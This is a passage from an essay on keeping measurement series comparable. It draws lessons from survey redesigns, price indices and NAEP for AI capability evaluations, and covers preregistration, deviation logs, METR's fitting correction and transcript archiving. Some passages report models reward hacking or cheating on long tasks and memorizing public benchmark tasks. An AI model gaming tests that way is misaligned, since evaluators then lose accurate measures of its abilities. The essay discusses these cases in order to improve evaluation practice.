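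The revised estimate assumes that the old method worked the same way in the 1994 parallel survey as it had in the main survey before then. But only 26% of the field interviewers who used the old method in 1994 had used it before, and most of the others were new hires. If their inexperience had raised the measured rate by 0.2 points, for example, the true value of N would be about 0.18 instead of 0.08. The lower figure has some outside support, since a separate model based on employment records and unemployment insurance claims also put the effect at about 0.08 points.

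The redesign had a negligible effect on the overall unemployment rate, but it changed some of the more detailed results substantially. It raised the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 and over by 69%, from a base of about 3%. It also changed the reported reasons for unemployment, raising the share of unemployed people who were returning to the labour market by nearly 8 percentage points, from about 25%.

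*What's Really Wrong With the Unemployment Rate*, a Financial Advisor article published after the correction, still gives the original estimate that the redesign raised the rate by half a point.

AI evaluators could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a few enthusiastic engineers run the new harness during a trial and repair every suspicious failure, while the regular staff run the old one with less time. The new harness will appear to raise scores, and some of the gain will disappear once its use becomes routine. If the two groups swapped harnesses halfway through and tested the same models throughout, the results would reveal much of this effect.

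### A survey that weakened before its replacement was ready

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has had the opposite problem, as its old Labour Force Survey deteriorated while the replacement was still in development. The survey's response rate fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. In October 2023, the ONS temporarily stopped publishing estimates based on the survey because it was no longer confident that respondents were representative.

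ONS was already running a replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which people answer mainly online. It had operated alongside the old survey since February 2022, and in November 2023 ONS still planned to switch in March 2024. The early results were promising, with higher response rates at every stage and about three times as many people in the quarterly data for Great Britain. But more households dropped out after their first interview, and ONS kept delaying the switch. *ONS efforts to transform Labour Force Survey hit staff wellbeing* (Markson, 2024) reports that in December 2024 the national statistician warned that the switch might not happen until 2027.

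At the end of 2026, the old survey is still the official source. ONS assessed the new one with its main users in July and concluded it wasn't ready. In *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, McKeown and Lambert (2026) expect another full assessment in July 2027 and, if that goes well, a switch in November 2027. By then the two surveys will have run side by side for almost six years.

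Six years of overlap may not produce a precise link between the old and new surveys. ONS changed the new survey's design in April 2026, and because it interviews households several times over several months, the full effect of those changes isn't visible yet. Only data collected since then come from the version meant to replace the old survey. Similarly, an AI evaluator who keeps improving a new task suite during the parallel run can't use the early runs to link the final version to the old suite.

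Running the two surveys together has also made both worse, as McKeown and Lambert acknowledge. Earlier in 2026, ONS had too few telephone interviewers for the old survey and completed fewer interviews than planned. This had a minimal effect on headline figures and a small but noticeable effect on estimates of hours worked.

Repairing the old survey created a further problem. Response has recovered since 2023, but the people who started answering again may differ from those who had answered all along. In October 2026, the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer. ONS said the survey improvements had probably raised its growth figures temporarily, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). The gap of 406,000 is only about 1.4% of all employees, but it changes whether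 employment appears to be rising or falling.

*Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes an attempt to measure this bias by linking survey answers to tax records. The work is at an early stage, and ONS advises people to consult the payroll data as well when they look at changes in employment. The uncertainty has already reached public debate. *We don't know how many people are unemployed* (Curtis, 2026) complains that ministers get credit or blame for changes that may not have happened.

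### Price indices and changing baskets

A consumer price index has to survive constant change in what it measures, because shops keep replacing the products in its basket. Agencies handle this by chain-linking. They compare each period only with the one before, using goods that they priced in both, and then multiply the changes together:

I(t) = I(t−1) × Σ p(t)q / Σ p(t−1)q

Here I is the index, p is the price of a good, and q is the quantity of that good in the step's basket. The basket can change between steps but not within one.

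Suppose, with invented prices, that a new phone replaces an old one.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone | $100 | $102 | – |
| New phone | – | $150 | $147 |

Comparing $147 with $100 would make phones look 47% more expensive. The chained index multiplies 1.02, for the old phone's 2% rise, by 0.98, for the new phone's 2% fall, so it shows almost no change in price. This method counts the $48 difference in year 2 as the value of a better phone. If part of that difference was a price increase introduced with the new phone, the index would leave it out.

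The equivalent for AI would be to compare each new model with its predecessor on the tasks in use at the time, then multiply the gains. This works better for time horizons, whose ratios are meaningful, than for percentage scores. It also avoids running the newest models on tasks from several years ago, but errors accumulate with each comparison.

Chained indices can also drift when shoppers change what they buy in response to prices. Suppose shoppers buy ten units each of two goods that cost $1 apiece. One goes on sale at 50 cents, and they buy 30 of it and only five of the other. Then its price returns to $1. In the first step, the cost of the original basket falls from $20 to $15, so the index falls from 100 to 75. The second step uses the sale-week basket, which costs $20 at the sale prices and $35 at the normal ones, so the index rises to 131 even though both prices are back where they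 started. Agencies reduce this problem by updating the basket less often, for instance once a year.

Something similar could happen in a chained AI series. Evaluators tend to add tasks that the current best model fails, and some of those failures will be bad luck. The next model would then score higher on these tasks even if it were no better. Evaluators could prevent this by rerunning the older model after choosing the tasks and using only the new result.

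### Routines that outlast the staff

Most of the people who started these series left long ago, and their successors depend on a few routines, such as writing down how the measurement works. The long-term NAEP test shows what happens when part of the description is missing. But a manual doesn't guarantee that two teams will get the same results. The 1994 survey staff did everything they could to apply the old and new methods consistently, but differences in caseload and supervision may still have affected the unemployment rate.

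Agencies also announce changes in advance. ONS has published the dates of its assessments and the conditions for switching. In its *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), the UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), also asks ONS to publish a list of the new survey's variables and an analysis of how its estimates differ from the old ones. ONS had fully met four of OSR's twelve recommendations by April 2026. Public commitments don't prevent delays, but a new manager can't quietly abandon them, and outsiders can see when a date has slipped.

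When a change does affect the results, agencies mark the break. NAEP's two results for 2004 are a good model for AI charts because they show the size of the change as well as its date. In 1994, BLS instead left its published history unrevised, and Polivka and Miller provided adjustment factors for researchers who wanted to compare figures across the break. An AI evaluator could leave old scores as first published and also offer a conversion, stating the conversion's error.

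The most expensive routine is running the old and new versions of a survey in parallel. During the 1980s, US officials tested several recommended changes to the Current Population Survey but didn't introduce them, because there was no money for a large overlap sample. This kept an outdated questionnaire in use for longer but avoided a break in the series that nobody could measure. In Britain, OSR has warned that running two surveys in parallel is stretching ONS's resources, which suggests that the budget also has to cover enough staff to run both properly.

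After losing staff during a federal hiring freeze, BLS stopped collecting prices for the consumer price index in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, in April 2025 and in Buffalo, New York, in June. It also reduced its samples elsewhere. When a price is missing, BLS normally estimates it from similar goods in the same area and uses prices from other areas only if it has to. By the middle of the year, about a third of these estimates used prices from other areas, compared with around a tenth in earlier years.

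The written procedures worked reasonably well. Staff had rules for filling the gaps, and BLS kept publishing the monthly index, even after the president dismissed the agency's commissioner in August. BLS also announced the cuts and published how often it was using the weaker kind of estimate, so outsiders could see that the data were getting worse, though not exactly how much this affected the results.

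Then a government shutdown halted price collection throughout October. BLS published no overall price index or unemployment rate for that month because its staff couldn't go back and collect the missing data. A manual can help a new employee take measurements, but it can't replace missed ones. An AI evaluator with excellent documentation will likewise have a gap in its results if nobody is free to test a model before its developer withdraws it.

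### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

The biggest difference between AI evaluation and official statistics is how fast AI capabilities change. The long-term NAEP test still uses objectives from around 1980, whereas the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in its standard setup rose from below 1% to 70% between March and November 2026. The parallel survey for the 1994 redesign ran for 18 months before the switch. At METR's January estimate of a 131-day doubling time, the leading time horizon would grow about 18-fold over 18 months, and the old test would probably be useless for the newest models by then. However, AI evaluators don't have to wait for monthly interviews and can run several models on two suites within weeks.

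AI evaluators also have an advantage over schools and survey agencies because they can give the same model both tests. A child who sits two versions of a reading test may get tired or remember the passages, so NAEP gives the versions to different groups and needs large samples to make the groups alike. A model with fixed weights starts afresh each time if the evaluator clears any saved notes. This makes parallel runs more precise, but only while the model is available.

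Agencies can usually check a suspicious result against another source. ONS has tax records, BLS had insurance claims, and NAEP's staff could ask about other reading tests. AI evaluators can compare their scores with those of other evaluators, but other evaluators often use similar tasks or the same harness, so the scores may share the same errors. NAEP's staff could also judge whether a result was plausible, because they knew that teenagers don't lose two years of reading ability in two years. AI evaluators can't rely on that kind of judgment. A sudden jump in a score may be an error in the setup, but recent models have made real gains that would have seemed just as unlikely beforehand.

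The last difference is that AI developers can train on the test. Students have little reason to prepare for NAEP, which gives them no individual scores, and few could find the questions if they tried. Developers benefit commercially from high scores, and their models can memorize public tasks, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Private tasks are safer, but an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's service has to send the tasks to the developer's computers.

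Reusing secret questions, as NAEP did, is a partial defence. After its first mathematics test, NAEP released about half of the questions to the public and never used them again. It kept the rest secret and reused them in the next test to measure change. An AI evaluator could likewise retire part of a suite in each round and use the remaining private tasks to link it to the next version. The evaluator would have to keep writing new tasks and use them in several rounds. By the early 1980s, NAEP had so few secret questions left from its earliest tests that the shortage became one of the main arguments for a redesign.

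## Fixing the protocol before the results are known

Preregistration means publishing or depositing a dated protocol and analysis plan before the results are known. ONS did something close to this when, before the next assessment, it published its conditions for switching surveys.

Unlike an internal plan, a final report or a reporting checklist, a deposited plan shows that the evaluator set the protocol before seeing any scores. Suppose an evaluator plans to give each model 2 million tokens per attempt. If the plan is only in an internal folder, someone could raise the budget after a disappointing run and edit the plan to match, and outsiders couldn't tell. A report written after the test could state the final budget accurately without mentioning that it was the third one tried. A reporting checklist would only ensure that the report states a budget.

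*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. Evaluators deposit their plan at the end of the third phase and explain any deviations in the final report. The paper warns that factsheets completed afterwards can give questionable practices a false appearance of quality.

The deposit can be private at first. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) registered its plan under an embargo and recorded the file's hash, a short code that changes if the file is edited. An evaluator with secret tasks could publish the hash immediately and the plan later.

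A sceptic mainly needs the protocol's date, as evidence that the evaluator didn't choose the rules to suit the results. The date also shows a successor which rules applied to which scores. To make the same decisions again, the successor needs enough detail about them, along with the reasons behind them.

### What a protocol can fix

**Models and settings.** In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) recommends specifying the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the temperature and the limits on tokens, time and retries. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 ways of testing whether models show anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The measured bias ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Capability scores may be less sensitive to these choices, but the simulation shows how widely results can vary when the setup is not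 specified. The protocol should also say which models enter the series, so that nobody can leave one out because it doesn't fit the trend.

**Scaffold and tasks.** For comparisons between models, OpenAI recommends a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. If evaluators may switch scaffolds, the protocol can state how much better an alternative must perform on the development tasks before they switch. It can also set criteria for new tasks. METR chose its new tasks fairly loosely.

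The protocol should give the number of attempts per task and say what happens when one fails for technical reasons. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) reran each invalid answer once, dropped it if the rerun also failed, and discarded a model's results if more than half its answers were invalid. Dropping answers makes sense when the model is a research tool, but in a capability test an invalid answer may be the model's own failure, so dropping it could inflate the score.

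OpenAI notes that GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours before METR's reviewers looked for reward hacking and about 6 hours afterwards. A protocol can define what counts as cheating, specify who reviews flagged attempts and require evaluators to report both figures.

Researchers can deposit the analysis code with the plan. The protocol also needs to state when to declare a break in the series. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* named the graphics card and driver in advance, allowed one change before the first replication run, which the researchers used, and required them to stop if either changed again. In a capability series, a further change could start a new version instead of ending the work.

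### Evidence from medicine and psychology

The best-known evidence comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

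Registration prevents researchers from measuring many outcomes and choosing the main one after seeing which gave the best result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main one, so without registration nearly half might have reported success.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Other things changed around 2000 as well. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin do rule out a shift from placebos to tougher comparisons, because about 60% of trials used placebos in both periods.

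Evidence from psychology is mixed on whether preregistration lowers the share of positive results. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. The preregistered studies had larger samples but no lower share of positive results, though three earlier comparisons had found a lower share. The largest gap, 44% against 96%, was for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. That review may explain part of the gap. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found significant results in 81% of preregistered studies and 97% of the rest, but only 26 of its 515 studies were preregistered.

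Researchers also often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first studies to earn a preregistration badge from a leading psychology journal. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details such as the analysis or the sample size. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan fully and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12).

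A later audit, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, found that only 28% of papers had either kept to the plan or disclosed every deviation. Fear may partly explain this. In a survey of psychologists, *Registered report*, 45% of those who had never preregistered worried that departing from a plan would damage their credibility, and 17% of those who had preregistered said they had run into this problem.

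Most of this research is about bias toward reporting too much success, and none of it tests whether two teams using the same plan years apart would get the same result. Biased results can still be comparable if the bias stays the same. Suppose several scaffolds are equally good, but chance gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator who tries three and reports the highest score will overstate the model's performance by about 2.5 points on average. This bias cancels in comparisons if every team does the same for every model. But if a new team tries ten scaffolds, the bias grows to about 4.6 points, and scores rise by about 2 points although the models are no better.

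Preregistration could prevent that rise by fixing how many scaffolds the team tries, or by requiring a fresh run of the chosen one. It can't make two scores comparable if their protocols differ, however early the evaluators registered those protocols. For a capability series, the audits are more informative than the heart trials. They show that researchers often change exclusions and analyses, both of which a successor would have to copy exactly, and that a plan can be too vague or too hard to find to be useful.

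### Preregistered AI evaluations

Preregistered AI evaluations are still rare. Most examples are single studies from 2026, such as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, and no major capability series appears to publish a preregistered protocol for each round. According to Carro and colleagues, AISI reported in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its work while maintaining quality. That suggests the practice is feasible for a government evaluator, but outsiders can't check results against an internal plan.

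*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three leading models after locking the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts. If the researchers later find a flaw in a criterion, they leave the locked file as it is so that readers can still see the original rule. They rely on the file's version history to expose tampering. A copy held by a third party would be stronger evidence that the file is unchanged, because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history.

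*Qistas* (2026), a fairness test, is a good example of how to register an unfinished protocol. The scoring rules for one part weren't ready at registration, so the researchers planned to collect and store the responses but score them only after registering the rules in a dated amendment. A capability evaluator could do the same if a developer is about to withdraw a model before the new grader is finished. *Qistas* also requires two complete runs and counts a hypothesis as supported only if both runs support it.

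Some researchers register their protocol after seeing part of the data. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) disclosed that its researchers knew one model's accuracy on two benchmarks when they registered. The registration is therefore weaker evidence for those results than for the rest, but readers can take this into account because of the disclosure.

*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, includes a table of its deviations from the preregistered plan, some of them large. The researchers had planned to apply a structured evaluation to all 3,600 responses in the main run and to exclude pilot data. Only 245 of those responses got a structured score, and 540 of the 785 structured scores came from a pilot. The researchers also added a short system prompt where the plan had none, a change that would probably be enough for a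 new version number under Inspect Evals' policy. Calling the study "preregistered" without listing these changes would have been misleading, but the table lets readers judge each result.

Thomas and colleagues address a problem specific to AI, which is that anyone can run a released model many times in private and then register the version of the test that worked. They propose registering a study before its model exists and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. To test the idea, they looked for setups that produced a false result on one model and checked whether the next model repeated it. In a task about food diaries, 32 of 44 false results (73%) disappeared on the next model.

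That figure is less impressive than it looks. A setup counted as producing a false result if it moved the answer by 3 points, which is well within chance for 100 diaries. In the study's table, 76% of all the diary results fell below that threshold anyway. Most of the false results were probably luck, and a rerun on the same model with new diaries might also have removed many of them. Even so, the idea suits a capability series, because the next models usually don't exist when the evaluator deposits the protocol. An evaluator with early access to a model should deposit the protocol before that access begins.

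### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, released draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It describes voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Its stated aims are validity, transparency and reproducibility, not comparability over time.

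NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has its own guidance for automated tests. This guidance leaves problems specific to agents, such as scaffold design, to other documents, including NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR.

NIST has also published a statistical method that, in many cases, estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and has demonstrated it on 22 models and three benchmarks. An evaluator who adopts it midway through a series should report results under both methods for a while, because readers might otherwise mistake a narrower interval for an improvement in the test itself.

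Later guidance puts more emphasis on flexibility. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing a customised assessment. This suits an organisation with an unusual application, but evaluations that will be compared over time need to use the same assessment.

An older NIST document is a better model for a series. The plan for NIST's ARIA evaluation programme (NIST, 2024) includes a dated revision history, so a successor can see which rules applied on any date. The first version is from 21 May 2024, and an entry for 5 June records a new rule that every application must go through all three levels of testing.

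### When a new model doesn't fit the plan

The main objection to a fixed protocol is that nobody can foresee how new models will behave, so a rigid plan could understate their capabilities, just as an outdated harness can. For a safety decision, that could be worse than having results that aren't comparable over time.

Preregistration still allows changes. Vaccaro suggests writing decision rules for problems that evaluators can anticipate. For example, if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, the evaluators give the model 500 more tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder questions. Such a rule might have helped *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which needed unplanned statistical tests because many of the models' answers were at the top or bottom of the scale.

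The protocol can allow each model a limited amount of extra elicitation time for problems that nobody anticipated. The evaluator publishes the result obtained with this extra time separately from the fixed-setup score. The limit keeps the effort similar across models, but it may be too low for a very unfamiliar one. If the model might be dangerous, the evaluator should exceed the limit and record the extra work.

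A more practical objection is that planning takes time, and evaluators often have only days to test a new model. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol suits neither very short timelines nor routine tests whose methods are already standard. A capability series still needs a protocol because evaluators make many decisions in it without a written rule. A standing protocol also reduces the planning time for each round, since the team writes it once and then needs only a short amendment.

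### A quarterly coding test

Suppose a team tests new models on coding tasks every three months. The figures in this example are invented. Before the first round, the team deposits these rules.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Models | Each listed developer's most expensive general-purpose model on the first day of the quarter |
| Fixed core | 200 private tasks, one scaffold, four attempts per task, 2 million tokens per attempt |
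| Host faults | Rerun the attempt up to twice; publish no score if more than 2% of attempts are still missing |
| Flagged attempts | Two reviewers judge separately and a third settles disagreements; cheating counts as failure |
| Analysis | Average success rate, calculated with the deposited code |
| Elicitation | Five working days and up to three alternative setups, tried on 40 other tasks |
| Break in series | The core changes, or an open-weight anchor's score moves more than 4 points from its first result |

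To qualify, an alternative setup has to solve at least four more of the 40 tasks than the core setup. The team then runs the best qualifying setup on the 200 core tasks and publishes that score on a second line. If none qualifies, the core score goes on both lines. Elicitation can raise the number of attempts per model from 800 to 1,760.

The 4-point limit for the anchor comes from the noise in its score. With n tasks and k attempts per task, the standard error of the difference between two rounds is

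√(2v/(nk))

where v is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. If v is 0.1, the standard error is 1.6 points. The rule would then give a false alarm in about one quarter in a hundred. It would catch a real shift of 6 points nine times out of ten, but a shift of 4 points only half the time. It could also miss a change that affects new models but not the anchor.

In the third quarter, a new model sends commands in a format that the core scaffold often can't read. During elicitation, the team writes a converter, and the model solves 25 of the 40 tasks instead of 17.

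| | Core score | Elicited score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's previous model | 44% | 49% |
| New model | 41% | 58% |

The new model is 3 points worse than its predecessor on the core line and 9 points better on the elicited line. Without a protocol, the team might have fixed the scaffold, compared the new 58% with the old 44%, and reported a 14-point gain that appears on neither line.

The team also keeps a log of deviations.

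| Date | Planned | Done | Scores known at the time | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Up to two reruns | Four reruns for 11 attempts, because of a long outage | None | At most 1.4 points on the core score |
| 7 August | Three alternative setups | Four, because one crashed | The 40 elicitation tasks | Elicited score only |
| 12 August | Two reviewers | One, because the other was on leave | Core score | 0.25 points, after a second review changed 2 of 800 results |

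The fourth column mainly helps sceptical readers judge whether the results could have influenced a change. The extra reruns can't have been a response to a disappointing score, because nobody had seen any scores yet. The single reviewer already knew the core score, so the second review was worthwhile. A successor can also use the log to improve the plan, for instance by naming a substitute reviewer.

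The team now wants to add the converter to the core. It deposits an amendment before the fourth quarter's models come out, gives the core a new version number, and runs the two models above on both versions of the core. Under the team's rule, this is a break in the series even if the older model's score doesn't change.

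## Keeping transcripts so that old results can be rescored

A deposited protocol shows that evaluators didn't adapt their rules to the results, but the rules or the code may still contain a mistake. If someone finds it a year later, the evaluators need records of the old attempts, because they can no longer run some of the models. METR corrected such a mistake in March 2026 using results it had stored.

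### METR's regularization correction

METR's S-shaped success curve has two parameters, the horizon h and the slope β, and the fit should choose the values that make a model's recorded results most likely. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised something slightly different:

10 × L − β²

L is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve explains the results, and β² is a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularization and use it to stop a fit from following noise too closely. Here it made every curve a little too flat, and METR now sees no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero.

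The penalty doesn't contain h, so the fitted curve still has to match the average success rate that METR observed. When the penalty flattens the curve, h shifts to keep that match. A strong model passes most tasks, and a flatter curve would predict too many failures on the short ones, so the fitted horizon gets longer. The horizon gets shorter for a weak model, which fails most tasks, because a flatter curve would predict too many passes on the long ones.

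In a hypothetical test with equal numbers of tasks lasting 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes, the penalty reduces the slope from 0.6 to 0.5 per doubling of task length.

| Model | Horizon without penalty | Horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Middling | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Strong | 256 minutes | 287 minutes |

In METR's series, removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), the first published figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours and the current one is about 12 hours, a drop of 17%. METR added the model on 20 February, so the higher figure was public for eleven days. The penalty also lowered most models' 80% horizons, because a flatter curve reaches 80% success only at much shorter tasks. The penalty is still in the code, but METR has raised the multiplier from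 10 to 100,000, which makes it too weak to matter.

To redo the fits, METR needed each model's success rate on each task, the tasks' human times, and the weights that stop large families of similar tasks from dominating the fit. It had these data even for o1-preview, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. If METR had kept only the published horizons, it couldn't have corrected them, because the size and direction of the error depended on each model's results across the suite.

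### What to store

The regularization mistake was easy to fix because it occurred in a step after grading. Fixing mistakes in the grading, or in how the harness ran the model, requires more detailed records.

| Item | Question it lets a successor answer |
|---|---|
| Full prompts and tool descriptions | Did both models get the same instructions? |
| Model outputs, tool calls and their results | Did the model do the task, find a leaked answer, or send commands the harness couldn't read? |
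| Final files | Would the same work pass a corrected grader? |
| Environment image | Does the old grader still give the old verdict on the old work? |
| Grader version and original verdicts | Did a score change because the grader changed? |
| Token counts, times and reasons for stopping | How many attempts ran out of budget? |
| Excluded and restarted runs | How would the score change if host faults counted as failures? |
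| Manual decisions and the reasons for them | Where did the old team draw the line on cheating? |

Evaluation software already saves much of this. UK AISI's Inspect writes a log for every task it evaluates (UK AISI, *Log Files*), including message histories and scoring decisions (UK AISI, *Log Viewer*). By default, Inspect saves the logs in a folder inside the directory where the evaluator started the run, so someone has to copy them to permanent storage before the machine is wiped or its owner leaves.

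A transcript's messages are often not enough to regrade a coding task. The grader for SWE-bench Verified runs tests on the code that the model changed, so a successor needs those changes and a working copy of the environment. With both, they can regrade old attempts without running the model again, within the limits of Harbor's rules.

The few failures on very easy tasks deserve special care. When METR tried changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. The original failures had flattened the fitted curve, which placed the 50% point further out. If a later staff member found that a software fault had caused those failures and corrected them, the published horizon could fall by a quarter. Staff can tell only from the transcripts whether the failures were the model's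 own mistakes.

Reviewers' decisions matter most on long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers found that at least 16% of the runs METR's graders had passed on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. An archive should hold the grader's original verdict as well as the reviewers' final one. A later team could then use both verdicts and the transcript to apply a new definition of cheating to every model in the series.

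A grader's answer key can change too. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models read handwritten prescriptions. It stores the accepted names for each drug ingredient with the correct answers instead of in the scoring code, so that a record "re-scores identically at any later date". But the tolerances for other fields are still in the code, so the archive also needs the right version of the code.

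### What outsiders did with METR's results

The data behind METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) are public and include a table that outsiders can use for refitting. Each row covers one attempt and lists the model, the task, the outcome and how long the task takes a human.

METR itself had already tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve after the March correction. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR repeatedly left out a family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions.

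Nguyen and Fithian used that version as the baseline for their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models. The baseline assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can be steep in one range and flat in another. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one for each model. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline to all the models together, so they had far more data to fit it with.

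Their second method uses item response theory to give each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

Here t is the human time and f is the shared spline. Two tasks that each take people an hour can now differ in difficulty for AI, and tasks in one family can all be harder or easier than their length suggests.

This method also accounts for similarity between repeated attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent, as the baseline assumes, a model would get the same result every time on about 60% of the tasks it tried, but it did so on 83%. We therefore learn less from six attempts at a task than we would from six independent results, and nobody could have discovered this from a single pass rate per model.

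Nguyen and Fithian tested both methods on task families left out of the fit, using 12 measures of prediction quality. Both did better than the baseline on all 12, though for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Predictions improved most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly identical curves, so the reanalysis changes older results in the series more than the latest ones.

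The second method also gives some support to METR's chart. It estimates each model's ability before converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these abilities match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track the models' relative ability well even where its figures in minutes are inaccurate.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* also reuses METR's data, turning the released run logs into a table of successes and failures on seven research tasks. But a table of outcomes can't show whether a pass was legitimate, and outsiders can analyse only what METR has released. ErnestScribbler, who reanalysed the human task times, had to ask METR for the data needed to check one possible bias.

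### Shared formats and missing settings

METR's table is easy to use because one organisation produced it all, but results from different evaluators come in many formats. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and a public collection that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

Each aggregate record describes one run, including who produced it, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. An optional second file stores the prompt, output and score for each item. For agents, it can also hold every tool call and the logs from the test environment. Converters produce these files from the logs of Inspect and two other harnesses.

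IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a collection of evaluation results in which contributors can't delete or quietly overwrite a record. They have to publish a correction or retraction, so a successor can see both the old score and the reason it changed. Conflicting results also stay in the collection. For example, LLaMA 65B has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the MMLU test because evaluators used different harnesses.

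Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a Stanford evaluation harness, and compared the results with the official records to show what the per-item files add. On one test, the old and new runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe, because the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order. On another, the official record contained only empty answers from the model Pythia, all scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. From the averages alone, this fault would have looked like a small difference in performance.

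Rescoring some metrics also requires the numbers used to calculate them. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, and evaluators calculate it per token or per word. Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, with exactly the same total error. A successor who has the total error and the token and word counts can convert between the two scores, but can't do so from either score alone.

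Many results in the collection also lack details of how the model was run. The platform that served the model is missing or marked unknown in 98% of rows. Averaged across the 31 source formats, evaluators reported the temperature 23% of the time and the limit on output length equally often. Replacing missing settings can be expensive. IBM Research reports an estimate that reproducing the collected results would cost up to $370,000, even without agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

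*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and applies it to 101,843 results. When two or more reports of the same model on the same metric give scores that differ by more than 5%, the tool's comparability signal flags them and lists the settings that differ. This is useful for a capability series because it compares one model in two setups.

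There is rarely enough data for the signal, because a single party supplied the results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, results in 94 of 181 groups differed by more than the threshold. Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting on a minimal list for rerunning the test. Results for agent benchmarks never included the evaluation plan or limits.

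A flagged difference may be due to chance rather than the setup, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation. If the threshold means 5 percentage points, two runs of an unchanged setup would differ by more than that about a quarter of the time on a 100-question test where a single answer's score has a variance of 0.1 across runs. Results without a flag may still not be comparable, since the setup may affect another model more.

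### What a transcript can't show

A transcript records what a model did in the old harness. It may contain signs that the harness held the model back, such as repeated commands in the wrong format, but it can't show how well the model would have done without that problem. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* makes a similar point about pass rates, which don't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks.

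Replaying an old attempt in a new harness works only until the new harness would have shown the model something different. From then on, the model might have acted differently, so the rest of the transcript isn't evidence of how it would behave in the new harness. An evaluator who still has access to the model could restore the saved environment at that point and let the model continue, but that would be a new run.

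Even changing a limit that the model never reached can cause this problem. Epoch AI's prompt for SWE-bench Verified states the model's token budget, and the scaffold adds a reminder of the remaining budget after every turn. A model that finished well below the limit may still have stopped sooner because of those reminders. The transcript shows that it didn't run out of tokens, but not what it would have done with a larger budget.

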